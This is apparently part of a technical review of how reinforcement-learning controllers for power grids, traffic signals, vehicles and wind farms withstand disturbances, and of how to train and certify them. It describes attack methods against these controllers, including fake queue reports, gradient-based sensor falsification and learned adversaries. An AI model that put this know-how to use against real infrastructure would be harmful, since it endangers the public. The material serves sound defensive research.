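A power-flow calculation gives the flows after the grid has settled, so Grid2Op's five-minute steps skip the seconds after a line trips, when voltage and frequency swing and a badly tuned controller could make the swings grow. The simulated grid can't become unstable the way the flexible beam did. A policy could pass every test in Grid2Op and still interact badly with the faster controllers on a real grid.

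The tests also largely omit errors in the plant model, which control engineers worry about most. Controllers that plan ahead use the same kind of power-flow calculation that the simulator uses to produce the outcome, so their forecasts can be wrong about demand, weather or attacks, but seldom about how the network responds. On a real grid, line data may be out of date, and a breaker may not be in the position that the software records.

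A small version of this problem occurred by accident in the 2026 entry. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain that, because of how its code interacted with the challenge platform, some of its estimates of how power shifts between lines were always based on the grid's initial layout, even after switching had changed it. The controller still did well, perhaps because it checked candidate actions in a full simulation before acting, but on a real grid that simulation could also be wrong.

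Readings in these tests normally arrive complete and on time. Krame Kadurha and colleagues note that a real installation of their controller would need a state estimator to supply its input at every step. Changing numbers just before a policy reads them does not test attacks that have to get past the estimator's checks, like the false-data attacks on grid measurements described earlier. None of the grid studies described here reports a test with late or missing readings.

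Some simplifications make the controller's job easier. De Mol and colleagues have the simulation reconnect lines automatically, so their policies deal mainly with rearranging substations. Ending the run at a blackout also limits what the tests can show about resilience. Recovery scores can cover a dip in performance that the grid survives, but not how well a controller would restore power after a blackout, when conditions would be far from its training data.

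The test grids are also small and usually have one controller that observes the whole grid. Real transmission networks have thousands of nodes, and several control centres may each observe only a part. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built with transmission system operators, for testing groups of learned controllers that share a grid, some with only partial information and strict physical limits. Current methods struggle on it, even though partial information is normal in grid operation and doesn't require an attacker.

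## Tests in traffic, vehicles and industrial plants

A traffic signal often works with partial information too, but it has a fallback that a grid lacks, a fixed-time plan that repeats the same sequence of green lights regardless of traffic. Because the plan uses no sensors, false readings can't affect it. Tests of learned signals can therefore compare a disturbed controller with a fixed-time plan as well as with its own normal performance.

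### False queues at one junction

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Haydari, Zhang and Chuah (2021) warn that attacks on intelligent transport systems may endanger lives. Experiments on learned signal controllers mostly measure a milder harm, time lost in queues. The controllers typically choose from a fixed list of phases, each of which gives green only to movements that can run together, so a wrong choice makes people wait but doesn't send two streams of traffic into each other.

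Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked a learned controller in a simulation based on the road layout and traffic demand of a real junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length and the waiting time at the head of the queue for each of eight lanes, then picks one of eight signal phases. The queue lengths come from radio reports. The attacker controls the reports for one of the four approaches and can only add vehicles that don't exist, up to 10 or 20 per lane.

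| Reports the controller receives | Average wait with up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait with up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random exaggeration | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Exaggeration chosen with a copy of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the largest permitted queue | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| None (fixed-time plan) | 38.9 s | 38.9 s |

The attacker in the third row chooses its false reports by watching which phases the signal selects, training a rough copy of the controller and looking for the report that most disturbs the copy. This method did no more harm than always reporting the largest permitted queue. Even an attacker that knew the controller's weights but had to obey the same limits raised the average wait to only 17.0 seconds with ten fake vehicles per lane.

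On the 14-bus grid, the attacker that had learned from whole runs did far more harm than the one that looked only at the next decision. The attacker at this junction had much less to learn, because it could only exaggerate. An attacker that plans several steps ahead might still do better, but Saleh and colleagues didn't test one.

With ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's own approach to the junction, but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. The controller gave the attacker's approach a green light 66 per cent of the time, up from 46 per cent. A driver could therefore have a selfish reason to attack, although it would save them only half a second.

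The controller in the table was also among the more vulnerable ones. Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, and with those, ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

Even with 20 fake vehicles per lane, the learned controller outperformed the fixed-time plan. It did worse than the plan only when an attacker could change every reading in either direction, which raised the average wait to 56.4 seconds. But the plan may have been easy to beat, since waits under the undisturbed controller were about a seventh as long. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used a stronger baseline, a well-tuned conventional signal that responds to detected vehicles. The learned signal reduced delays by only 11 to 31 per cent compared with that baseline.

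If the difference in Cologne were similar, a well-tuned conventional signal would keep the average wait at roughly 6 to 8 seconds, and even random exaggeration would push the learned controller's average wait above that. However, fake vehicles could also mislead the conventional signal, because it relies on detectors too.

### When a timer does better

In other tests, the learned controllers did perform worse than a fixed-time plan. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, disturbed the signals' readings in simulated networks of 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou, and measured average travel time. Their main comparison covers 48 cases, combining two learned controllers, three traffic data sets and four kinds of disturbance at two strengths each. Without a defence, the learned controller was slower than the fixed-time plan in 35 cases. In the worst Jinan case, trips averaged 521 seconds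 under the learned controller and 428 under the plan.

Two of the four disturbances were random noise, and the other two were targeted attacks that searched for the most harmful readings. At the higher strength, uniform random noise led to longer average trips than either targeted attack in five of the six pairings of controller and data set, though some of the differences were small. The same size limit applied to both, so the targeted attacks could have used those random values too. They therefore failed to find the worst case, and these tests can't show how bad it would be.

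The same noise did much less harm to max pressure, a conventional controller that follows a written rule favouring movements with a long queue before the light and a short one beyond it. Under the stronger uniform noise in one Jinan data set, trips took 321 seconds with a version of max pressure and 435 and 497 seconds with the two learned controllers. All three received equally noisy readings, so the difference must come mainly from how they made decisions.

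In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulated four junctions in Minnesota using county traffic data. At each junction they picked a signal phase at random and added false vehicles to its count, averaging from one to five depending on the test. The more they added, the more vehicles stood still under the learned controllers, while the fixed-time plan was unaffected. They present these results only as charts. They also trained each controller for just ten short episodes, so better-trained controllers might react differently.

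In CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". The claim holds for attacks that use false vehicle counts, but an attacker who could alter the stored plan or the commands to the lights could still disrupt the signals.

A fake vehicle can do more damage if it also reports other vehicles that don't exist. Some connected cars share what their sensors detect. An abstract published by CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes an attacker that invents one such car and the vehicles it reports detecting. The attacker used reinforcement learning to choose what to report and raised the average delay under a learned traffic-signal controller by 62.5 per cent.

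These delay figures all come from simulation. Li and colleagues also connected a controller to four roadside radars and a commercial signal unit at a real junction. Over 9.16 hours, the controller produced a decision in 99.79 per cent of cycles and never recommended anything outside the signal plan. This shows that the equipment can work together in real time, but the trial didn't test whether it can withstand faults. They timed their model for repairing bad readings separately, and tested it on an hour of recorded detector data with half the channels switched off. Because the data were recorded, this wasn't a closed-loop test.

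### Late commands and blocked lanes

Some problems may harm a learned traffic signal more than false readings do. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulation and moved them to a second, which stood in for the real world and differed from the first in a known way. They covered ten road networks and 33 kinds of mismatch, including noisy detectors, snow and restrictions on the order of signal phases.

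Late commands caused the largest increase in travel time. The controllers made a decision every ten seconds, but in the second simulation each decision took effect 20 to 60 seconds later, as can happen when a signal has to finish a countdown first. By then the queue that justified the decision may have cleared. The usual surveys of attacks leave out timing, so tests modelled on them would miss this weakness.

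Controllers performed much better under delay when they predicted traffic conditions at the time the command would take effect. Training under the same delay without prediction helped far less. Fixes for failed detectors were less reliable. Detector failure caused the smallest typical loss of any sensor problem, yet on many networks even the best available fix made travel times longer than leaving the controller unchanged.

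A blocked lane causes a different problem, because the road has changed even though every reading can be accurate. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) placed stationary vehicles in randomly chosen lanes and let other drivers slow down, change lanes or find another route once they learned of the blockage. On a grid of 16 junctions, average travel time under one learned method rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. Part of that increase was unavoidable, since a blocked lane delays people under any controller.

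Under two other methods, trips on the same grid became only about 60 and 25 seconds longer when something went wrong. The method with the smallest increase was still slightly slower, because its trips went from 217 seconds to roughly 240, while the other's went from about 160 to about 220. On a larger network based on Ingolstadt, however, the method that had been slow on the grid adapted best. Its trips averaged 303 seconds during incidents, compared with 334 for a simple rule that serves the busiest movement.

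Training with incidents didn't reliably help. Policies trained on ordinary traffic often handled blocked lanes better than policies trained with blockages, possibly because the latter had adapted to the particular incidents in their training. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which policies trained with incidents were more resilient, but it compared them with conventional baselines, not with policies trained on ordinary traffic.

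### Where the harm starts in a car

A bad decision in a car can cause a crash within seconds, and it can be hard to tell whether the perception model or the decision rule caused the error. Testers can isolate the decision rule by giving it its inputs directly, without the perception model.

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested a simulated driving policy that receives 25 numbers describing the traffic and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. A gradient attack on those numbers raised the collision rate from 3 to 50 per cent on a motorway, and from 1 to 69 per cent where two streams of traffic merge. The policy used no camera or image classifier, so the extra collisions came from its response to slightly wrong numbers.

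The collision rates may overstate the risk in practice, because the attack requires full knowledge of the policy's neural network and can alter all 25 numbers at every step, without having to keep a vehicle's reported position consistent with its reported speed. Adding random noise on top of the attack halved the motorway collision rate to 25 per cent, which suggests that the harm depended on quite precise values.

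*EMPERROR* (2024) uses a model that imitates the mistakes of three camera-based object detectors and passes those mistakes to a learned planner, the component that chooses the car's path. Minor, plausible detection errors were enough to make the planner drive unsafely. A planner less sensitive to small errors might have avoided this.

Bad sensor readings can also cause a crash when the controller follows written rules instead of a learned model. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) simulates a car programmed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, with an attacker who gradually falsifies the following car's measured speed. Machine learning is used to detect the attack, not to control the car. The controller's readings pass through a Kalman filter, which combines each reading with a prediction to remove random error, but a small error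 that is always in the same direction doesn't average out. In the simulation, the gap between the cars first grew, then shrank to almost nothing.

Small errors can also build up in learned driving policies. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an attacker slightly altered what several policies observed as they crossed an intersection. All the existing policies in the comparison crashed, but only after 15 to 20 steps.

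The car may also not respond as the planner expects, even when the readings are correct. *Shift & Drift* (2026) disturbed the simulated vehicle's motion with either independent jolts or a drift that persisted from one step to the next. Planners that had learned by imitating human drivers did badly under both, and drift lowered two of their scores for safe and efficient driving by about ten points more than jolts did. A planner trained by reinforcement learning kept driving safely and making progress.

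This fits the theory of imitation learning. However, the imitation planners had some training on disturbed positions, and the planners also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning caused the better result.

### Railways, air traffic and process plants

Railway control centres have more time to decide than a car's control system does, but each decision affects more vehicles. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe growing interest in using reinforcement learning to reschedule and reroute trains, which railways traditionally do with mathematical optimisation. Researchers can train policies for this task in Flatland, a simulator in which many trains share a simplified track network. Flatland can make trains break down at random for a number of time steps. The trains behind must then wait or take another route, and a poor choice can leave two trains facing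 each other with no way past.

Train breakdowns in Flatland, like the blocked lanes in the traffic tests, change the physical system but leave the readings accurate. Good performance under breakdowns would therefore be weak evidence of how well a policy handles a false report of a train's position.

Air traffic researchers use simulators such as the open-source BlueSky. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the main limit on how many aircraft an area can handle is how much traffic its human controllers can monitor. Some proposed tools therefore recommend changes to traffic flows up to seven days ahead, which gives staff time to review them. A late or wrong recommendation from these tools does much less harm than one from a tool that has to separate two aircraft within minutes.

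The Tennessee Eastman process, a process-engineering benchmark published in 1993, simulates a chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and other linked units. Its built-in disturbances include faults that attacks on reinforcement learning mostly leave out, such as cooling-water valves that stick and chemical reactions whose speed slowly drifts. The simulation shuts the plant down if reactor pressure or certain other variables cross their limits, so a test can record whether a learned controller keeps the plant running, as well as how much quality or output the plant loses.

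In a thesis, Kiernan attacked learned controllers in CityLearn, a simulator for managing the energy use of groups of buildings. The controllers shift electricity demand to suit the grid. The attacks could do significant harm, mainly by wasting energy or moving demand to the wrong time, and they were hard to detect when the changes they made were kept small. Some types of learned controller withstood them far better than others.

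### Time, safe stops and coupling

These differences affect how much a given error matters. The following comparison is approximate, because conditions vary widely within each sector.

| Plant | Time to react | Safe stop | How trouble spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission grid | Minutes for many overloads, seconds for instability | None | Power from a lost line moves to other lines at once |
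| Traffic signals | Seconds to minutes | A fixed-time plan | Queues reach other junctions and drivers change route |
| Car | Less than a second to several seconds | Yes, but it takes distance | Mainly to nearby vehicles |
| Railway | Seconds to brake, minutes to reschedule | Yes, for each train | Trains behind have to wait |
| Air traffic | Minutes to separate aircraft, days to plan flows | None in the air | Diverted aircraft crowd other airspace |
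| Chemical plant | Seconds to hours | Shutdown, which is costly and carries its own risks | Material and heat pass between units |
| Building cooling | Minutes to hours | Usually, because cooling can pause | Mainly through the shared power supply |

A vehicle may not be able to stop safely right away. The road-design formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for drivers approaching an incident allows 2.5 seconds to react and then assumes steady braking. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car would travel about 70 metres during the reaction and 115 while braking. Software that reacted instantly would still need the 115 metres and about eight seconds at that fairly gentle rate of braking. Harder braking would shorten both, but a car whose sensors miss an obstacle until it is 30 metres away can't rely on stopping in time.

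Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared electricity, railways and air traffic, and found that railways and air traffic have the most similar decision problems. However, these two sectors differ greatly in whether they can stop safely. A dispatcher who doubts a train's reported position can hold the train at a signal while someone checks. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its controller must find a safe path with whatever information is available. Air traffic is like the grid in this respect, because generation has to keep matching demand while operators investigate.

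A stop that is safe for one vehicle can harm the wider system. A stopped train delays the trains behind it, and stopping every train whenever a reading looked odd would soon bring the network to a halt. A test therefore has to include enough of the network to capture these effects. Saleh and colleagues attacked one junction, but they note that false reports on a road network could also affect neighbouring signals. Those signals might contain the disruption or make it worse, which can't be determined by testing a single junction.

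## Training controllers to withstand disturbance

In the traffic tests, including a disturbance in training didn't reliably prepare a controller for it. Signals trained with blocked lanes often handled blockages worse than signals trained on ordinary traffic. Researchers have developed more systematic training methods, which differ mainly in how they choose the disturbances.

### Randomising the simulator

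Domain randomisation is the simplest of these methods. It changes the simulated plant between training runs:

1. Draw the plant's physical parameters at random from chosen ranges.
2. Run the controller for one episode with those parameters fixed.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more reward, then return to step 1.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare many robust training methods, including this one. For their simulated walking robots, they randomly varied gravity, body shape and motor strength within 10 per cent of their normal values.

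Suppose p, the change in the scalar plant, is drawn uniformly from −0.2 to 0.2 in each training episode. With a gain of 0.2, the loop is stable when p is 0, but deviations grow when p is above 0.1, which happens in a quarter of episodes. Training on these episodes would raise the gain, and at 0.6 the loop is stable for every p in the range.

However, randomisation improves average performance, so rare failures can remain after training. If a policy gets no reward in one draw out of 100 and does well in the rest, fixing that failure would raise its average reward by only about 1 per cent.

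### Training on falsified readings

Adversarial training exposes a controller to disturbances chosen to do harm instead of random ones. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* applies it to the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test network, with 20 solar systems added. The controller sets the solar inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries once an hour. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate.

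The attacks alter each voltage reading by at most δ = 0.1, where 1 is the nominal voltage. That is a large error, as wide as the whole permitted band from 0.95 to 1.05. The one-step attack moves every reading at once:

ŝ = s + δ × sign(∇ₛ J)

J measures how strongly the readings push the controller towards the action it rates worst. The gradient ∇ₛ J shows whether raising or lowering each reading would increase J. The multi-step attack changes the readings in 20 smaller steps of 0.0125 and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a reading is more than 0.1 from its true value, the attack moves it back to that limit.

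During the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, the controller sees only accurate readings, because strong attacks any earlier made training unstable. After that, the training program falsifies the next state about half the time and minimises

loss = ( r + γ × max Q⁻(ŝ′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

Here r is the reward and ŝ′ is the falsified next state. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network, kept to stabilize training. The estimate for the current action therefore accounts for a false reading at the next step.

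The researchers trained three controllers and tested each for 50 simulated days. A violation is one bus outside its voltage limits for one hour.

| Controller's training | Readings in the test | Average reward per day | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accurate | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | One-step attack | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | Multi-step attack | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| One-step attacks | One-step attack | −9.43 | 0 |
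| One-step attacks | Multi-step attack | −10.35 | 257 |
| Multi-step attacks | One-step attack | −9.16 | 0 |
| Multi-step attacks | Multi-step attack | −8.49 | 0 |

The one-step attack reduced the ordinary controller's reward more, but the multi-step attack caused almost twice as many violations. The reward combines voltage deviations with power losses and the cost of operating equipment, so it can fall a long way without many buses leaving their limits. Conversely, when the controller trained on one-step attacks faced the multi-step attack, its reward dropped by less than 1 point, but its violations rose from 0 to 257.

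A test should therefore count violations separately from reward and record their size, because a count alone does not distinguish a bus slightly over the limit from one far over it. The test should also count switching operations. The controller trained on multi-step attacks made 8.69 switching operations an hour under the one-step attack and 6.24 under the multi-step attack, so it prevented violations partly by switching equipment more often.

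These results are encouraging but limited. The ordinary controller broke voltage limits 650 times even with accurate readings, so it may simply have been poorly trained. Both test attacks are also chosen only for their effect on the controller's next decision. On the 14-bus grid, an attack of that kind did little damage to a policy, but a trained attacker then defeated the same policy.

Adversarial training has failed badly elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial MDP, trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with false readings in half of all steps. With accurate readings, it earned a reward of 174, compared with 3,168 for a robot trained the ordinary way. Under the strongest attack, it earned 42, compared with 733.

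*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why this can happen. Disturbances build up over a run, so an attack of fixed strength is often either too weak to teach the controller anything or too strong for any policy to cope with. The paper proposes adjusting the strength to how critical the current state is. Delaying the attacks, as in the voltage study, is a cruder way to keep training from becoming impossible.

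### Penalising changes in the policy

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a penalty on policies that react strongly to small changes in their readings. Training then minimises

loss = ordinary RL loss + λ × average over s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)) ]

B(s) is the set of false readings allowed in state s, D measures how differently the policy acts on the true and false readings, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. For a controller that outputs a number, D is essentially the squared difference between the two commands. The worst false reading is hard to find exactly, so one version of the method calculates an upper limit on D from the network's structure and minimises that limit. Training doesn't require any runs under attack.

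A simulated humanoid robot trained with this version received a reward of 4,690 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 884 after ordinary training. Its reward with accurate readings was also higher, at 6,401 compared with 5,271.

The penalty comes from Zhang and colleagues' theorem that bounds the loss of reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a mistake in the theorem's constant, but correcting it changes the bound by only about 1 per cent when γ = 0.99.

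A more serious difficulty is that a steady output doesn't guarantee good control, as shown by the lowest gain on the scalar plant and the robot arms trained with noisy readings. The ordinary part of the loss has to counteract this, so the choice of λ matters a lot.

How well a penalty appears to work also depends on how thoroughly testers search for attacks. Andam and colleagues tested eight training methods on three simulated robots, using 2,328 trained attackers for each combination of method and robot, while earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Under the most harmful attackers, a two-legged walker trained with the basic penalty scored 401, compared with 6,129 when not attacked. Zhang and colleagues had reported more than 2,000 for the same penalty, robot and limit on false readings. The two teams' controllers weren't identical, so the larger search may explain only part of the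 difference.

Such a search takes a lot of computing time. Training one of these controllers took two to three hours, whereas attacking it with the full set of attacks took 1,382 hours of processor time.

### Opponents that learn

Training can also use an attacker that learns from whole runs. The controller and the adversary take turns:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the controller against it.
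2. Hold the controller fixed and train the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the controller's.
3. Repeat.

The best-known versions are RARL, whose adversary pushes on the system being controlled, and ATLA, whose adversary alters the controller's readings. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the RARL adversary could push on a walking robot's feet with a force of up to 5 newtons. One version of ATLA adds the penalty on policy changes and gives the controller a memory of 100 steps so it can detect a persistent error.

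*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces training against an external adversary to 2005 work by Morimoto and Doya, who drew on H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs for the worst disturbance. Controllers trained against such disturbances often also cope better with changes in friction or mass.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares a conventional flight controller with one trained against an adversary that changes the simulated aircraft's dynamics. The learned controller tracked its target more closely under both random and adversarial model errors, and used 6 to 7 per cent less control effort.

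Taking turns can also make a controller alternate between weaknesses. On the scalar plant, suppose one adversary applies a constant sensor error of size ε. The long-run deviation is then kε / (k − 0.1), which gets smaller as the gain rises, so the controller learns a gain just under 2.1. An error that flips sign every step is now far more harmful, so the next adversary switches to it. Against that error, the deviation is kε / (2.1 − k), so the controller learns a gain just above 0.1. This makes it vulnerable to the constant error again, and the cycle can repeat forever.

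A controller trained against both adversaries does better. The worse of the two deviations is smallest at k = 1.1, the best possible gain for this plant. RAP, a 2020 method covered in the survey of defences in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), trains against a population of adversaries for this reason. Most of the robust training methods in that survey, including RAP, RARL and ATLA, were tested on MuJoCo, a physics simulator used mainly for jointed robots.

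### A wind farm with two turbines

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, compared these approaches on a simulated wind farm. A turbine leaves a wake of slower air behind it. A front turbine turned slightly away from the wind loses some power, but it steers its wake away from the turbine behind, which can raise the total power.

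The farm had two turbines, seven rotor diameters apart. The wind blew at 6 to 7 metres per second, within three degrees of the line between them. Every ten seconds, the controller adjusted how far each turbine was turned from the wind. Its reward compared the farm's power with a baseline in which both turbines simply face the wind:

reward = power with the controller ÷ baseline power − 1

The controller read the wind speed, wind direction, turning angle and power output at each turbine, and kept the previous ten readings of each. The adversary could shift the speed readings by up to 4 metres per second, direction by 10 degrees, turning angle by 20 degrees and power by 0.5 megawatts. Each error could change by at most a tenth of its limit per step, so an error took 100 seconds to reach full size. For comparison, another controller was trained on ordinary noise, which combined random variation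 in speed and direction with constant errors within the same limits.

Quick and colleagues tried three ways of training a controller and an adversary together:

- In an arms race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary then trained against that controller.
- In synthetic self-play, each new controller trained against a random mix of all earlier adversaries and ordinary noise.
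- In self-play, one controller and one adversary trained at the same time.

The best controller came from the arms race. In its worst case it produced 7.9 per cent more power than the baseline, while the controller trained on ordinary noise produced 39 per cent less. One adversary fed in false readings, including zero power from the rear turbine. The noise-trained controller responded by turning the turbines so far that Quick and colleagues think a real machine would probably break. Against the same adversary, the best controller produced 15.76 per cent more power than the baseline.

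That controller was the seventh in its arms race, and later ones weren't necessarily better. The sixth had effectively lost the ability to handle ordinary noise, and the ninth had lost the ability to operate with accurate readings. Controllers trained against the mix of opponents did best with accurate readings in nearly every round, but they too lost earlier abilities after the eighth. Later adversaries in both schemes also lost some of their earlier ability, doing less harm to an engineer-designed controller than the first had done.

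Neither scheme converged. Self-play appeared to settle, but with the adversary dominating the controller, and Quick and colleagues think that probably none of the three schemes will ever converge. An operator therefore can't just train for longer and use the final controller. Someone has to test every generation and choose one, and the choice may favour a controller that happens to suit the test. The study used the same five wind conditions to select the best controllers and to compare them.

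The 7.9 per cent gain is therefore weak evidence of what another training run would achieve. Quick and colleagues warn that repeating the training with different random seeds would almost certainly give different results. Their simulation also had no added turbulence, which would have made the wake and the sensor readings less regular. The wind always came from nearly the same direction, so a controller that held a sensible angle and largely ignored its sensors might have done well too, but they didn't test one.

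The engineer-designed controller in the study had a safe worst case without adversarial training. It uses the measured wind speed and direction to calculate how far to turn each turbine away from the wind. It performed very well with accurate readings. False readings could make it choose useless angles, but its design prevented its output from falling below the baseline. In four of the adversarial tests, its output was very close to the baseline.

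This protection relies on a trusted measurement of the true average wind direction, which the adversary can't alter. The turbines apply the calculated angles relative to that direction, so they might turn all the way round if the adversary could change it. The baseline depends on the same assumption. Still, an operator with such a measurement could rule out a 39 per cent loss through the controller's design, without having to anticipate the attack.

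### Disturbances outside the training

Controllers trained against an adversary can do much worse when they face a new kind of disturbance. *ARMOR* (2025) tested drone controllers on types of sensor attack absent from their training. A controller trained against an adversary with RARL crashed more often and drifted further off course than the ARMOR controller. ARMOR learns a compact description of the drone's state from training runs that include attacks, and it doesn't need a trained adversary. But it also performed poorly when several sensors were attacked at once.

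Larger comparisons give similar results. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 simulated tasks with disturbances to readings, actions and the plant. In the tasks tested, existing robust methods often did poorly even when only one part of the loop was disturbed.

Chen and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2026. Their main test covers 14 robust methods, six ordinary ones and 220 disturbances. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 100 are fixed reference points for each task. Robust methods scored an average of 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones under the mildest disturbances, but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe, and both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew. The comparison slightly favours the ATLA methods, which trained for about 5 million steps, while the ordinary version of the same algorithm trained for 2 million.

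Engineers can't choose a method solely by the disturbance it was designed for, because that didn't reliably predict where it would perform best. The version of ATLA with a memory, which trains on false readings, performed best against both false readings and altered commands. A controller trained with randomised physics performed best against changes to the plant, but also against delays.

Disturbances were hardest to withstand when several occurred together, and the two strongest methods that Chen and colleagues tried then fell below half their normal score. In a hopping task, delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes the robot fall. Few adversarial training methods include delay, although late commands also did the most harm to traffic signals controlled by machine learning.

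Chen and colleagues also found that a method can score highly while exceeding its limits. Two methods scored 99.6 per cent on a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of runs and the other in none. The first was trained with an explicit penalty for exceeding the limits.

### The cost in normal operation

Making a controller more robust often reduces its performance under normal conditions. Results from Andam and colleagues show this even though all eight of their methods are designed for robustness. For each robot, the table compares the method with the highest normal reward with the one that did best in the worst case.

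| Simulated robot | Best normal reward | Same method, worst case | Best worst case | Same method, normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 5,903 | 3,728 | 4,802 | 4,983 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 1,487 | 2,617 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,403 | 185 | 4,644 | 5,585 |

The walker lost 13 per cent of its normal reward, but its worst-case reward became 25 times higher. The hopper lost 26 per cent, and its worst-case reward rose by only about a third. These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they usually are, because Andam and colleagues trained many controllers with each method and reported the one that performed best under attack.

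In other experiments, the training program chose λ. The engineer set the largest acceptable loss of reward under attack, and the program raised λ when the estimated loss exceeded this tolerance and lowered it when it didn't. A stricter tolerance didn't always help. With one method, the runner's reward under attack was 4,680 at a tolerance of 20 per cent, but only 888 at 10 per cent.

The final controllers did not always meet the tolerance. The most robust hopper had a tolerance of 20 per cent but lost about 42 per cent of its reward. The tolerance is a target rather than a guarantee because the training program works from estimates and leaves out some terms of the mathematical bound.

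Training a controller to withstand disturbance doesn't always worsen its performance in normal operation. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid improved, and so did the voltage controllers. With accurate readings, the voltage controllers' rewards were −6.88 and −6.73 after adversarial training, compared with −7.11 after ordinary training. However, the voltage study trained only one controller of each kind, so these small differences could be due to chance.

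For a power grid or a factory, a small loss in normal operation could outweigh a large gain under attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose robust training reduces output by 2 per cent on an ordinary day and saves 40 per cent on a day with an attack. It then raises average output only if attacks happen on more than about one day in 21. It may still be worthwhile if an attack could damage equipment or injure people, but the average reward wouldn't show that.

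### Dependence on the simulator

All these methods normally train the controller in simulation. Schott and colleagues call the difference between a simulator and the real plant the reality gap. Randomisation and adversaries can prepare a controller only for the parts of that gap that the simulator can represent.

The flexible beam shows how this can fail. Randomising the mass, friction and motor strength in the rigid model would not produce the vibrations that made the real loop unstable, because the model has no equation for bending. An adversary searching every combination of those values for the most harmful one would not produce them either. Training in grid simulators that calculate only settled flows has the same limit.

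An engineer can partly compensate by using wider ranges and stronger adversaries, but this may make the controller overcautious. Measurements from the real plant can narrow the ranges if they come from the conditions in which the controller will operate. Ordinary operating records, however, may contain few examples of the faults the training is meant to cover.

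## Proving properties of the closed loop

Tests and training runs cover only simulated disturbances. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every disturbance in a stated set. Most certificates for neural networks cover one output at a time, but a controller is safe only if its successive outputs keep the plant within its limits throughout.

### From one output to every later state

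Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, proved properties of neural networks that classify a grid's operating point as safe or unsafe. These networks consist of units, called ReLUs, that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A yes-or-no variable for each unit records which of the two it does, so linear equations and inequalities can describe the whole network. An optimisation program then searches all inputs x′ near an operating point x for the one that comes closest to changing the answer:

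minimise (score for "safe" − score for "unsafe") over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

If the minimum is above zero, the network classifies all of these inputs as safe, so none of them is an adversarial example. If the classification can change, someone still has to check the grid itself, because the altered operating point may really be unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the method to test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses.

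A proof like this is stronger than any number of tests, but it covers only a single classification. With a gain of 0.05 on the scalar plant, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the command by only 0.005, so the controller would get an excellent certificate of this kind even though the plant still drifts away.

With a gain of 0.6, the same error can change the command by 0.06, or 12 times as much. But if the deviation starts between −1 and 1, the next one is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.06 = 0.56 in size, which is still in that range. The same calculation applies to every later step, so the deviation never leaves the range. Control engineers call such a range an invariant set. The proof depends on the plant's equation as well as the controller's.

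### Two tools from classical control

The small-gain theorem gives a condition for a whole loop to be stable. The gain of a component here is the largest possible ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input, where size means the square root of the sum of squares over the whole run. The condition is

gain of the plant × gain of the controller < 1

A disturbance then comes back smaller each time it goes round the loop, so its effects add up to a finite total. The theorem assumes that the plant and the controller each have a finite gain on their own. It requires no other information about the controller, which can therefore be a neural network.

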